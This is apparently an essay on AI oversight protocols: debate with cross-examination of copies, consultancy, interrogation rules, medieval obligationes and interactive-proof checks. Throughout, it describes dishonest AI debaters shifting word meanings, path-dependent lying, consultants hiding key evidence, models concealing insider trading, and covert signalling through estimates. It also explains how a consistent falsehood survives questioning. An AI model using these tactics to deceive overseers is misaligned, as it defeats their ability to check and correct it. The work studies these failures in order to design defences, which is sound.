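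In reply, the author argued that such failures can be a reason to refine the rules instead of returning to simpler ones, and suggested testing a structured protocol alongside a plain one. This seems the right test, because a rule that looks sensible, such as the penalty for late objections, may change debaters' behavior in ways its designer didn't expect.

Elasky's other objection is that human debaters have to present their whole case at the start, in the constructive speeches. If AI debaters did the same, debate could decide only questions whose full argument is short enough for them to write out, which limits it to the complexity class MA. The original hope was that two debaters could settle a question by following one path through an argument far too large to state.

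The same issue had come up in 2020, when a commenter on the update by Barnes and Christiano suggested that both debaters first write out a detailed argument and then quote from each other's text. This would make it easy to catch a debater in a contradiction or an unsupported claim. Barnes agreed that it would work for arguments of manageable length and said it was close to how she imagined running debate in practice.

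A may well be able to write out its full case for the patch, and B would then have no excuse for objecting late to a flaw that was there from the start. If an argument is too large to write out, A has to add new claims as the debate goes on. A rule against late objections then has to count from when A makes each claim, because B can't object to it before then.

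## What does questioning separate copies of a debater add?

A commitment store records A's sentence "every caller checks for null values", but not what A meant by "caller". Suppose every function that calls the patched code directly does check, but some functions that call it indirectly don't. If B attacks the premise, A can say it meant only direct callers. If B attacks the step from the premise to "the patch is safe", A can say it meant indirect callers too. Each reply is consistent with the record, but no single reading of "caller" supports the whole argument.

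Barnes and colleagues kept seeing this trick in their physics debates, especially after their rules made debaters narrow the argument to one short claim. To counter it, they let a debater question a copy of its opponent that hadn't seen the attack.

### The iceberg's displacement

In one debate, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Displacement is the volume of water that the iceberg pushes aside, and "the iceberg" can mean two things:

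- The ice alone. More of the ice ends up under water, so its displacement does increase. But the water doesn't rise, because the air bubble was pushing water aside before.
- The ice and the air together. If their displacement increased, the water would rise, but it stays the same.

The premise is true only of the ice, but the conclusion requires it to be true of the ice and air together. The honest debater could try to explain this to the judge, but that was hard in 250 characters, and Barnes and colleagues found that it didn't work reliably. The judge also couldn't simply rule against anyone who spoke ambiguously, because honest debaters do too.

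Asking which meaning the debater intended is enough when there are only two. But "displacement" was also ambiguous. It could refer to the space the ice takes up under water, the larger volume of water its weight pushes aside, or even displaced air. If the debate is too short to settle every ambiguity, the dishonest debater can always switch to another meaning.

Under the OpenAI rules, the honest debater can put its question to a copy of the opponent as it was when it wrote the claim. The question and answer can have up to 200 characters each, and the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes. Here the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and air below the waterline or only the ice. Three things can happen:

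1. The copies usually answer "only the ice". The honest debater quotes this and attacks the inference, because more ice under water doesn't mean that the total displacement has increased.
2. The copies usually answer "the ice and the air". The honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air, which now counts as part of the iceberg, escapes instead of sinking.
3. The copies refuse to choose, or answer that neither option is right. The honest debater rephrases the question and, if that fails, quotes the refusal as evidence of evasion.

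Barnes and colleagues only hope that the honest debater can win when the copies refuse. An honest debater may also have good reason to reject both options, so the earlier specification's rule for unclear questions should apply to copies too.

### Why the copy must not see the attack

If the honest debater attacked the premise first and then asked its opponent what "the iceberg" meant, the opponent would know to answer "only the ice". A saved copy can't tailor its answer this way because, as Barnes and Christiano explain, it doesn't know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine. If the copies stick to one meaning, the honest debater knows where the flaw is before choosing what to attack. If their answers vary, the honest debater can show the judge two contradictory ones.

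In dialogue-game terms, this amounts to a backdated commitment. The debater never said during the debate that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone, so the usual effect rules would not add that to its commitment store. The protocol needs an extra rule under which a copy's answer binds the debater from the moment the debater made the claim.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a version in which a debater can erase its opponent's memory of the debate at any point and ask whether a proposition is true or false. The answer carries over into the main debate, where the opponent is penalized for contradicting it. This also deals with "path-dependent lying", in which a debater changes its answer depending on how the debate has gone, without needing ambiguous words. Suppose that if B doubted that the tests had covered f, A would say f runs constantly, but if B complained that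 f was slow, A would say it hardly ever runs. If B raises only one of these objections, the debate will never contain both statements. With its memory erased, A has to say whether f runs constantly without knowing which answer will help.

Language models are easy to copy. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that a designer can run the same model several times or remove the earlier messages from its context. Human debaters are harder to copy. Barnes and colleagues sketched a game for teams of two, in which one member of each team leaves the room before the debate. If debater A thinks debater B has changed what they meant, B's partner comes back, reads only the early part of the debate and answers the same question as B. A's partner then sees both answers and wins the debate by guessing correctly which one came from B's partner.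 But a commenter noticed that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should accuse the other at once.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) suggests another reason to question copies that missed the exchange. In its experiments, models judged whether pieces of code were correct, and a single round of debate erased most of their disagreement. Their agreement afterward was therefore poor evidence that they were right, and an overseer who wanted to use their disagreement to find errors had to record it before the debate.

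### Arguments too large to write down

In theory, questioning separate copies of a debater lets debate settle harder problems, those in the class NEXP rather than just PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a checkable proof, even if the proof is exponentially long.

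Questioning separate copies adds power by removing ambiguity. Suppose A claims that a program will run for a trillion steps without a fault. B could ask A to describe the computer's memory at the halfway point, then attack whichever half of the run contains the mistake. This works if A can write down the whole memory. If the memory is too large for the judge to read, A can describe it only vaguely, for example as "the queue is nearly empty". Some memory states that match this description fit the first half and others fit the second, but none fits both, so A can defend whichever half B attacks.

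B can ask copies of A about single bits of the memory. If the copies answer consistently about every bit, A is as committed as if it had written out the entire memory at every step. B can then trace the error to one step that involves only a few bits. If A changes one of those bits to avoid being caught, B asks fresh copies about it and shows the judge the contradiction.

This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano later decided that they had been too optimistic about what it meant for real debaters. If neither debater can locate the flaw in a long argument, their copies can't either. A newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, avoids some of these arguments but has no counterarguments. The UK's AI Security Institute lists bringing back counterarguments and cross-examination as an open problem.

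### What Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove

Brown-Cohen and colleagues study debaters with limited computing power. In their definition of debate with cross-examination, the debaters and the judge can question independent copies of either debater, and the judge can read selected parts of the transcript. The copies can't communicate with each other.

Their theorem covers any yes-or-no question that a step-by-step procedure can answer in T steps, some of which may need a human judgment about a text of length l. In the table, O(...) means "at most proportional to", so the figures for a million steps leave out constant factors.

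| Cost | Bound | If T is a million |
|---|---|---|
| An honest debater's computing time | O(T log T) | About 20 times the work of running the procedure |
| The judge's time | O(l log T) | About 20 times the length of one text |
| Human judgments | O(1) | At most one |

Doubling the procedure to two million steps would raise the factor of 20 only to 21, and the judge would still need at most one human judgment.

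In the protocol, A writes out every step of the procedure, and B points to one that it thinks is wrong. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it uses, and rules for A if the step is correct and for B if it isn't. If A's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest B can find it by running the procedure itself.

The judge in this protocol only uses its permission to read selectively, and nobody questions a copy. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses "cross-examination" for this arrangement, in which one side writes everything out and the other picks a step. The theorem therefore supports making a debater commit to its whole argument in writing. It gives much less support to asking copies what a word meant, because every step in the procedure already has a definite meaning.

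### How often would an honest debater look inconsistent?

Language models can answer the same question differently each time. Barnes and colleagues let a debater ask copies of its opponent the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes. Suppose copies of a dishonest debater give their most common answer 70% of the time. All ten will give it only about 3% of the time (0.7^10), so the questioner finds an inconsistency about 97% of the time. But if copies of an honest debater give their most common answer 95% of the time, all ten will give it only about 60% of the time (0.95^10), so the questioner can make the honest debater look inconsistent about 40% of the time.

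Asking more questions makes the most damaging answer less informative about which debater is dishonest. A copy of the dishonest debater departs from its main answer six times as often as a copy of the honest one (30% against 5%). When the questioner can choose from ten answers, it finds an inconsistency in the dishonest debater only 2.4 times as often as in the honest one. With 50 answers, it almost always finds one in the dishonest debater, but it also finds one in the honest debater 92% of the time.

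The judge should therefore see how many copies disagreed. The next table uses the same invented consistency rates and assumes the copies answer independently.

| Copies questioned | Answers that must differ from the main one | Dishonest debater fails | Honest debater fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | At least 1 | 97% | 40% |
| 10 | At least 2 | 85% | 9% |
| 10 | At least 3 | 62% | 1% |
| 30 | At least 5 | 97% | 2% |

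Questioning thirty copies takes little compute, and the judge only has to read the totals. But the software that asks the questions should report every set of answers. If B could try twenty different questions on ten copies each and report only the worst result, an honest A would fail the three-answer test about one time in five.

The totals don't help if the question is bad. A commenter on the OpenAI write-up pointed out that a debater could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that honest copies would disagree about it. One safeguard would be to ask copies of the questioner the same question about the same text. If they disagree just as much, the question is probably causing the disagreement.

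Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a second protocol for cases where human judgments vary, and it doesn't treat disagreement as a fault. In their example, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in that study. If the other AI objects, human raters look at the study, and the first AI wins if close to three quarters of them see the flaw. Similarly, a debater could state in advance how consistently its copies would interpret a word, and fail only if they were much less consistent than that.

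The protocol's constants are far too large for practical use. Even if a small error about the raters changes the final answer by no more than the size of that error, the judge needs about 20 million human judgments to settle one disputed step. This number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, which is what the theorem is meant to show. But a practical test would have to accept much rougher estimates.

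Accepting rough estimates also gives debaters room to manipulate the judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater in this protocol can shift its estimates slightly to convey information unrelated to the question, with little effect on its chance of winning. Each round may convey very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for small errors that persist over several rounds, which limits this tactic but gives the judge more work.

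### Did the debater ever decide what it meant?

Even a fair count of the answers doesn't show why the copies disagree. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options and told each to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When each model was later asked which option it had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten.

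Every run had exactly the same text up to "DONE", so the model was in the same state each time and could not have held a secret 3 in one run and a secret 7 in another. It made a choice only when it had to name one, so the different answers don't show that the models lied about their choices.

The models were very consistent when the earlier text contained a choice. When the instructions named option 8 as the secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of their answer probability. In a separate test, both models recovered the number listed under the chosen option in all 160 cases. When the earlier text included a model's own randomly sampled choice, the model kept to it about 99% of the time.

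A debater who writes "the iceberg's displacement increases" may never have settled what "the iceberg" includes, and each copy may invent a meaning when asked. Disagreement between copies then shows that the argument is unclear, but not that the debater lied. The OpenAI rules tell the judge to rule against a debater caught lying, but doing so here would be too harsh. It seems better to suspend the claim until the debater defines its terms, since a claim without a settled meaning can't support a conclusion.

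An overseer could look for deliberate shifts in meaning by comparing copies of the debater that have seen different attacks. If half the copies answer "only the ice" whichever part of the argument is under attack, the debater was probably just vague. If nearly all answer that way after an attack on the premise and hardly any do after an attack on the inference, the debater's meaning depends on what it needs to defend. Even this doesn't prove dishonesty, because people also tend to interpret their own words charitably.

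Shkolnikov used a similar comparison to study concealment. The models played a trader who had acted on inside information, and they were more inclined to hide this from a manager who didn't already know than from one who did. The difference was 59 percentage points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the questions were worded positively, but only 8 and 1 when they were worded negatively. Anyone comparing copies should therefore try several wordings.

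Debaters could also write down their definitions before the debate, in notes that their copies can read. If this made an honest debater's copies 99.9% consistent, ten of them would show an inconsistency only 1% of the time, instead of 40%. The improvement would probably be smaller, since it is easier to remember the number 8 than to apply a definition to an unexpected question. If a model decides what a term means in private reasoning, its copies need to see that reasoning too, or an honest debater will look inconsistent. A dishonest debater could also keep notes, but writing down one meaning of "the iceberg" would commit it to a flawed argument.

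When B asks what A meant by a claim, a dialogue game could have software put the question to thirty copies of A as it was when it made the claim. If at least 26 gave the same answer, that answer would enter A's commitment store as part of the claim. Otherwise the claim would have an open challenge, and A would have to restate it with a definition or withdraw it.

### A game that may never settle

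Barnes and colleagues suspect that debate with cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides use, at least one side would want to change its own. The dishonest debater wants its copies to agree with each other, but it doesn't want its opponent to predict what they will say.

They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, and they can't coordinate in secret. If a team always plays rock, its opponents can predict this and play paper. If each player picks a move at random, teammates match only a third of the time.

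In training, a dishonest debater might learn to say that "the iceberg" means only the ice. Its opponent would learn to attack the inference, the dishonest debater would switch to the other meaning, and the cycle could repeat. This would do little harm if the honest debater could beat every version, but it is also learning, and it might forget how to counter earlier tricks as it gets good at countering the latest one.

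Private notes might help here too. If teammates in rock-paper-scissors could write down a random move that their opponents couldn't see, they would be unpredictable and consistent. The game would then have its usual equilibrium, in which each team plays each move a third of the time. In a debate, hidden notes would do little to protect a dishonest debater, because its opponent could question a copy before deciding which part of the argument to attack.

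## Can consultancy and interrogation be specified when no opponent objects?

In a debate, B knows enough to find the flaw in A's case and gains by pointing it out. In consultancy and interrogation, the overseer has to find the flaw despite knowing less than A. Rules can require that A answer questions, that its statements be recorded, and that it acknowledge any change to them, but the overseer still has to think of the right question.

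### Rules for questioning one AI

Much of the earlier debate specification still works if the overseer takes B's place and argues for nothing. These rules cover both formats:

1. The overseer can ask a question, ask "why?" about a recorded statement, ask for evidence, or demand that the AI resolve a contradiction. None of these moves commits the overseer to anything.
2. The AI must reply to each of these in its next turn. It can say "I don't know", and if a question is unclear, it must state a reading and answer on that reading. Each part of a question stays open until the AI answers it, and the AI may not rely on anything it has refused to answer.
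3. Every answer enters the AI's commitment store, together with the question.
4. To retract an answer, the AI must name it and say what replaces it, if anything. The old answer stays visible, and whatever rested only on it now has an open "why?".
5. To demand a resolution, the overseer quotes the statements that seem to conflict. The AI must withdraw one of them or explain how they can all be true.
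6. The overseer can check any answer against a fixed body of evidence, such as the program's source code and logs. The AI must withdraw an answer that fails.

Rule 5 is milder than Hamblin's "resolve", because an overseer who understands the subject less well than the AI will sometimes see a contradiction that isn't there. If the AI contradicts an earlier answer without marking a retraction, both answers stay in the store and the overseer can use rule 5.

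The two formats differ in what the AI is trying to do:

| | Consultancy | Interrogation |
|---|---|---|
| Side | One answer, which the designer assigns or the AI chooses at the start | None |
| Burden | The AI must persuade the judge that its answer is right | The AI must support any statement the overseer challenges, but has no overall case to prove |
| Withdrawing the main answer | The AI loses | The account changes and the questions continue |
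| Ending | The judge has heard enough, or the rounds run out | The overseer has no questions or contradictions left, or the rounds run out |
| Result | A verdict on one answer | A list of statements that passed a check, failed one or never faced one |

An AI under interrogation can correct a mistake without penalty, but a consultant that discovers its answer is wrong can't admit it and still win. Interrogation therefore suits an overseer who wants to know what happened, while consultancy suits one who has to accept or reject a particular answer.

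### A medieval game for an answerer

Medieval logicians also wrote rules for someone who only answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* traces the game, *obligationes* or "obligations", to treatises from the early thirteenth century. These are the oldest known works devoted to it, although Aristotle had discussed disputes between a questioner and an answerer long before. The opponent lays down a thesis, usually an obvious falsehood, and the respondent agrees to defend it. The opponent then puts forward one sentence at a time, which the respondent grants, denies or occasionally doubts. Walter Burley's treatise of about 1302 contains what became the standard rules:

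1. Grant the thesis whenever the opponent puts it forward.
2. Grant whatever follows from the thesis and the answers so far.
3. Deny whatever conflicts with them.
4. Answer everything else by the facts, as far as you know them.

Suppose the respondent is neither in Rome nor a bishop, and accepts the thesis "You are in Rome." The opponent proposes "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop." The respondent grants this because it is true, since the respondent isn't in Rome, and it neither follows from the thesis nor conflicts with it. The opponent then proposes "You are a bishop." The respondent has to grant this too, because the thesis rules out the other alternative. If the opponent had started with "You are a bishop", the respondent would have denied it as false.

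Burley knew that the order mattered. He also noted that the opponent can use a false thesis to prove any other falsehood compatible with it. This seems ideal for an overseer, who could use a false claim about f to prove a falsehood that is easy to check, such as "The test folder contains a test for f."

The trick works only if the respondent grants a sentence that is true only because the thesis is false. Richard Kilvington, one of Burley's critics, wanted the respondent to answer as if the thesis were true, and a dishonest AI would behave more like that. Someone who was in Rome but wasn't a bishop would deny "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop", so the opponent couldn't begin the proof.

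Another critic, Roger Swyneshed, made the order irrelevant by judging each sentence against the thesis alone. His respondent may grant "P or Q" while denying both P and Q. Under that rule, an overseer could not demand that an AI reconcile its answers, so Burley's version is the better model for a commitment store. Uckelman has recast obligationes as a formal dialogue system for checking consistency.

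*Medieval obligationes as logical games of consistency maintenance* (Dutilh Novaes, 2005) describes obligationes as a game in which the respondent loses by conceding a contradiction and wins by staying consistent for an agreed time. A respondent can therefore win while defending something both players know to be false.

### Why questions alone can't expose a consistent falsehood

A respondent who reasons perfectly can always win under Burley's rules, provided the thesis doesn't contradict itself. The argument takes four steps:

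1. At the start, the record contains only the thesis, so it is consistent.
2. The opponent proposes a sentence. If it follows from the record, the respondent can grant it without creating a contradiction. If its denial follows from the record, the respondent can deny it just as safely.
3. If neither follows, the record is compatible with the sentence and with its denial, so either answer is safe.
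4. The record is therefore still consistent after the answer, and the same reasoning applies to the next question, and to every question after that.

This argument holds whether or not the thesis is true. An AI that says f checks for null values can defend that claim even if it doesn't, however many questions the overseer asks. Asking more questions may catch an AI that forgets an answer or misses an implication, but a more capable AI will make fewer of these mistakes.

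Evidence the overseer can check changes the result only if it contradicts the AI's claim. If the overseer can read f's source code, the code contradicts the claim that f checks for null values, so the AI has to give up the claim once the overseer asks about the relevant line. But if the claim is compatible with everything the overseer can check, the four steps still work, even when the overseer adds all that evidence to the record at the start. For example, the AI can keep its claim if f arrives as compiled code and the logs don't show how it handles null values.

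An AI may not know what the overseer can check. Suppose the overseer asks what f does when it finds a null value, and the AI says that f writes a warning to the log. The log shows that f received a null value last Tuesday but contains no warning, so the AI has to withdraw its answer. If it had seen the log first, it could have said that f skips null values silently, which is consistent with the log. The overseer should therefore get the answer on record before revealing the evidence. Questioning separate copies of the AI can also reveal answers that change with the direction of the questions, but it won't catch copies that all tell the same consistent falsehood.

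### Consultants who hid the evidence

In the consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran in 2023, the judge saw only the consultant's arguments and the verified quotations from the story that the consultant chose to reveal. The judge could ask anything and stop at any time, but incurred a small penalty for each extra round.

Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning sometimes brought it out, but there was no opponent to quote the passage the consultant had left out. On average, judges scored 1.24 points below perfect. They would have lost only 1 point if they had stopped immediately and given each answer a 50% probability.

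GPT-4 was much worse at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because its lies were easy to spot and judges kept some doubts even when it was honest. GPT-4 is now very old, so this result is weak evidence of how well current systems can deceive.

Elasky and colleagues describe two extensions of this work from 2024. Akbir Khan and colleagues also used stories that the judge couldn't read, and debate again beat consultancy. Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker models to judge stronger ones on mathematics, code, logic and questions with images. Their judges could often see everything relevant to the answer, and debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller.

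These comparisons favour debate, because judges who hear both sides should usually do better than judges who, half the time, hear only the wrong side. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) therefore measures instead how much more an AI gains by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. For example, a judge might give the AI's answer a probability of 0.8 when the AI is telling the truth and 0.6 when it is lying. The advantage of telling the truth is then log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29.

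By this measure, consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer without advice and rewarding the AI for agreeing, and worse than showing the judge a single argument with no chance to reply. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. They used only 100 school mathematics problems and one weak judge, GPT-4o mini, but the result suggests that letting the judge ask questions can help the AI more than the judge.

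### Debate against consultancy in 2026

In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a judge had to decide whether an AI's solution was correct. The paper used the fairer, open form of consultancy, in which the AI defends its own solution. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1. If 60% of the solutions were right, a judge who accepted them all would be 60% accurate but would score only 0.375. The next table gives their results for eight combinations of task and models.

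| Task | AI / judge | Solution only | Solution and its author's defense | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
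| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight cases. It made no clear difference for the weakest Qwen judge on either task, or for gpt-oss on code. But part of debate's advantage came from consultancy's poor results. On math, every judge did worse after reading the author's defense than after reading the solution alone, and gpt-oss did only as well with debate as with the solution alone.

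When Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts of the less capable models, they found that a full consultancy led the judge to agree wrongly much more often. In their code experiments, adding a second consultant gave the judge more advocacy but nobody to check it, and didn't close the gap with debate.

They conclude that debate helps only above a threshold of judge ability, which varies by task and depends on more than how many problems the judge can solve. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles on its own but gained 14 points from debate, while Qwen3-4B could solve 52% of the coding problems and gained nothing.

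A judge above the threshold checks what the critic says, but judges below it mostly summarized the arguments. In a sample of its correct verdicts on code, the gpt-oss judge had checked the solution itself in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. The critic also has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, or it has nothing to add. For gpt-oss and the weakest Qwen judge on code, neither condition held, so the experiments can't separate their effects. The critic and judge always came from the same model family, so they may have shared blind spots.

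Even judges above the threshold may have relied heavily on the critic. The larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues call much of this behavior probable rubber-stamping, although the critic may also have made its mistakes on the hardest problems.

None of these judges asked questions. Elasky and colleagues omitted them because preliminary tests with a Qwen model had shown no significant benefit. Their results therefore compare a one-sided speech with a two-sided one, and don't show what a skilled questioner with the rules above could achieve.

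### Answers that commit to nothing

Lawyers question witnesses who have good reasons to avoid committing themselves. In *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026) collected 3,325 questions and answers from cross-examinations in three American criminal trials and had people annotate some of them. Their method classifies each answer by whether it helps the witness's side, harms it, does neither, or commits the witness to nothing relevant. It also accounts for whether the answer is relevant, clear, believable and consistent with earlier answers.

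In one trial, a prosecutor asked an expert on police coercion how many states and how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert. He replied that no state ever had. The prosecutor had to ask again about courts before the expert mentioned a case in which related testimony had been rejected. A commitment store would show no contradiction between these answers. Rule 2 therefore keeps each part of a question open. With the question about courts still on the list, even an inattentive overseer would know to ask it again.

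Zheng and colleagues first score an answer 1 if it is helpful, 0.5 if it is neutral, −0.5 if it makes no relevant commitment and −1 if it is harmful. They then adjust the score for how the witness gave the answer, so a harmful admission lowers the score less if it is vague or indirect. When the same expert conceded that "perhaps" no record showed the police feeding the suspect information, the hedge made the concession less harmful.

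If a judge in a consultancy reacts in the same way, an AI that expects the truth to hurt its case has an incentive to avoid the question. Rule 2 forbids it to rely on an answer it refused to give, but this matters little if the honest answer would destroy its case. For a question that could decide the outcome, the overseer could treat a refusal as if the AI had given the more damaging answer. "I don't know" should not count as a refusal, since it may be true, though in a consultancy it still leaves the AI without support for its claim.

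Somebody also has to recognize evasive answers. The language models that Zheng and colleagues tested generally had a limited grasp of how answers helped or harmed a witness. Larger models did better, but models trained to reason at length often did worse, partly because they overcomplicated the answers. Software can list the questions that have no reply, but until newer models prove better at judging answers, a person should decide whether a reply answers the question.

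### How many checks are enough?

If only checkable answers can expose a consistent falsehood, the overseer needs to know how many checks an answer should pass. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works this out by adapting interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier of a claim. Here an AI is the prover and a person is the verifier. The guarantees need five conditions:

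- The claim is definitely true or false, and neither it nor the evidence changes during the review. If the AI revises its answer, a new review begins.
- If the claim is false, a correctly performed check passes with probability at most q, whatever the AI says.
- The person performs each check correctly with probability at least c, even if the AI presents its answer in a confusing way.
- If the claim is true, an honest AI gives a usable answer with probability at least a.
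- The person has time for enough checks to reach the threshold for acceptance.

The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. If a check fails, the person rejects the claim and the review ends. Each passed check divides the score by 1 − c(1 − q), the highest probability that a false claim would pass the check as the person actually performs it. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, the person accepts only when the score reaches 20.

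This works because the score of a false claim can't rise on average, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The bound holds even if the AI adapts its lies to the questions. For a true claim, the chance of acceptance is at least the product of a × c over all the rounds, so every extra check also gives the person or the AI another chance to make a mistake.

Suppose A claims that every caller checks for null values, and the program has 100 callers. In each round, the overseer picks a caller at random and asks A to point to the line that does the check. If only one caller lacks the check, the overseer has a 1% chance of picking it, so q is 0.99.

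| Chance of performing a check correctly | Passed checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim, if A always answers well |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 332 | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 299 | 74% |

The paper makes the same point with a conference schedule that has 100 requirements, and notes that reviewing such a schedule would take more than 20 rounds. For the patch, the overseer would do better to read all 100 callers once. Random checks are more useful when each one has a good chance of exposing an error anywhere in the answer. For example, a test for matrix multiplication multiplies both sides by a random vector and catches a wrong product at least half the time. With the reliability figures the paper assumes, five such tests keep the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3% and accept a correct one at least 91% of the time.

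Clarifying questions don't change the score, and neither does an answer that merely agrees with earlier ones. The overseer can still choose some questions on a hunch. But if only half of the questions are random checks, the guarantee requires about twice as many passed checks, because it is calculated as if questions chosen on a hunch would find nothing.

Nobody has yet measured how reliably people perform such checks on an AI's answers. The paper includes simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 without any prescribed checks or running score. Sonnet was instructed to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 difficult science questions. Haiku accepted 6% of the wrong answers, and 9% when Sonnet was also told that it was facing a smaller model and had to keep up a convincing defense.

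On a harder set of questions, where Sonnet gave its own answers, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong first answers and 25% of the right ones without change. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to tell which replies deserved more scrutiny. On the same questions, a stronger questioner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted nearly three quarters of GPT-5.5's right first answers and 37% of its wrong ones.

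## What do the formal guarantees prove?

Theorems about dialogue games and AI debate, like the 5% limit on accepting a false claim, hold only under certain conditions. Dialogue-game theorems usually concern the exchange itself, such as whether it ends or whether the winner is the side whose arguments still stand. Debate theorems usually show that the judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play as well as possible, which may be too hard for real debaters. Neither kind of guarantee implies the other. For example, a dialogue can follow every rule and still end in a false conclusion.

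### Will the argument end?

Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003), in *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, study software agents that argue from a finite list of facts. They prove that a dialogue must end if agents aren't allowed to continue after repeating a move, because they eventually run out of new moves. This guarantee alone allows very long dialogues, since an agent may offer any set of its facts as reasons, and 30 facts form more than a billion sets. Their persuasion protocol has a much tighter limit, with the length of a dialogue growing only in proportion to the longer of the two agents' lists.

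The protocol is short partly because it is rigid. If B has a stronger argument against A's claim, the dialogue can end before A gets to attack that argument. The agents also cannot retract anything.

Even cooperative agents can finish a dialogue without finding an answer that follows from their combined knowledge. For example, A might know two rules: the patch is safe if every caller checks for null values, and it is safe if the patched code never returns a null value. B knows that the patched code never returns one, so together they can prove that the patch is safe. But in the simplest protocol for joint inquiry, A offers one rule at a time. If A starts with the rule about callers, B has nothing to add and the dialogue ends. Parsons and colleagues fix this by letting A offer all its relevant rules at once, but even this protocol can miss a proof.

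Termination is harder to guarantee for language models, which can repeat a point in new words and look up new facts during the argument. Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, similarly considers termination results of limited practical value, because players learn things as they argue and can always filibuster by challenging another premise. A limit on the number of rounds is cruder than a termination theorem, but it ends the argument whoever is debating.

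### What does it cost to choose a legal move?

Some rules say which moves an agent may make given what it knows. Parsons and colleagues describe three kinds of agent:

- A confident agent can assert anything for which it has an argument.
- A careful agent must also check that it has no stronger argument for the opposite.
- A thoughtful agent needs an argument that survives every counterargument it knows, taking into account the replies to those counterarguments.

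Checking whether any argument exists takes the least computation of these tests, and checking whether an argument survives takes the most. Even the first can be slow. The agent has to find premises that are consistent with each other and all needed to imply the claim, and no known method tests consistency quickly in every case.

Strict tests for asserting and accepting claims protect the listener. If both agents assert and accept claims only when they have no stronger argument for the opposite, the speaker can convince the listener only of claims that the speaker believes more strongly than either agent believes the opposite. But a listener who accepts any claim that comes with an argument will believe whatever the speaker argues for.

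An overseer can't rely on the speaker's test, because a dishonest debater would skip it. The listener's test is more useful, although a weak judge may lack the knowledge to find the stronger argument on the other side.

### The winner and the arguments left standing

Prakken gives a rule for deciding who is winning at any point in a dialogue. A move is "in" if the other side has conceded it or if every attack on it is "out". Otherwise it is out. The side that made the opening claim is winning if that claim is in.

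Here is a small tree of moves about the patch. Moves 3 and 5 are separate branches, because both answer move 2.

| Move | Replies to | Status after move 4 | Status after move 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A: The patch is safe. | Nothing | Out | In |
| 2. B: Why? | 1 | In | Out |
| 3. A: Because every caller checks for null values. | 2 | Out | Out |
| 4. B: f doesn't, because it crashed on one last week. | 3 | In | In |
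| 5. A: Because the patched code never returns a null value. | 2 | Not yet made | In |

After move 4, B's objection stands and defeats A's only reason, so A has no good answer to "Why?" and is losing. Move 5 supplies another answer, so A is now winning, although its first reason is still defeated.

Prakken proves that, under certain conditions, A is winning exactly when the premises still standing justify A's claim. Here, "justify" means that A's argument survives every counterargument those premises support. A judge can therefore find the winner by following the replies, without a separate program to work out what the premises imply.

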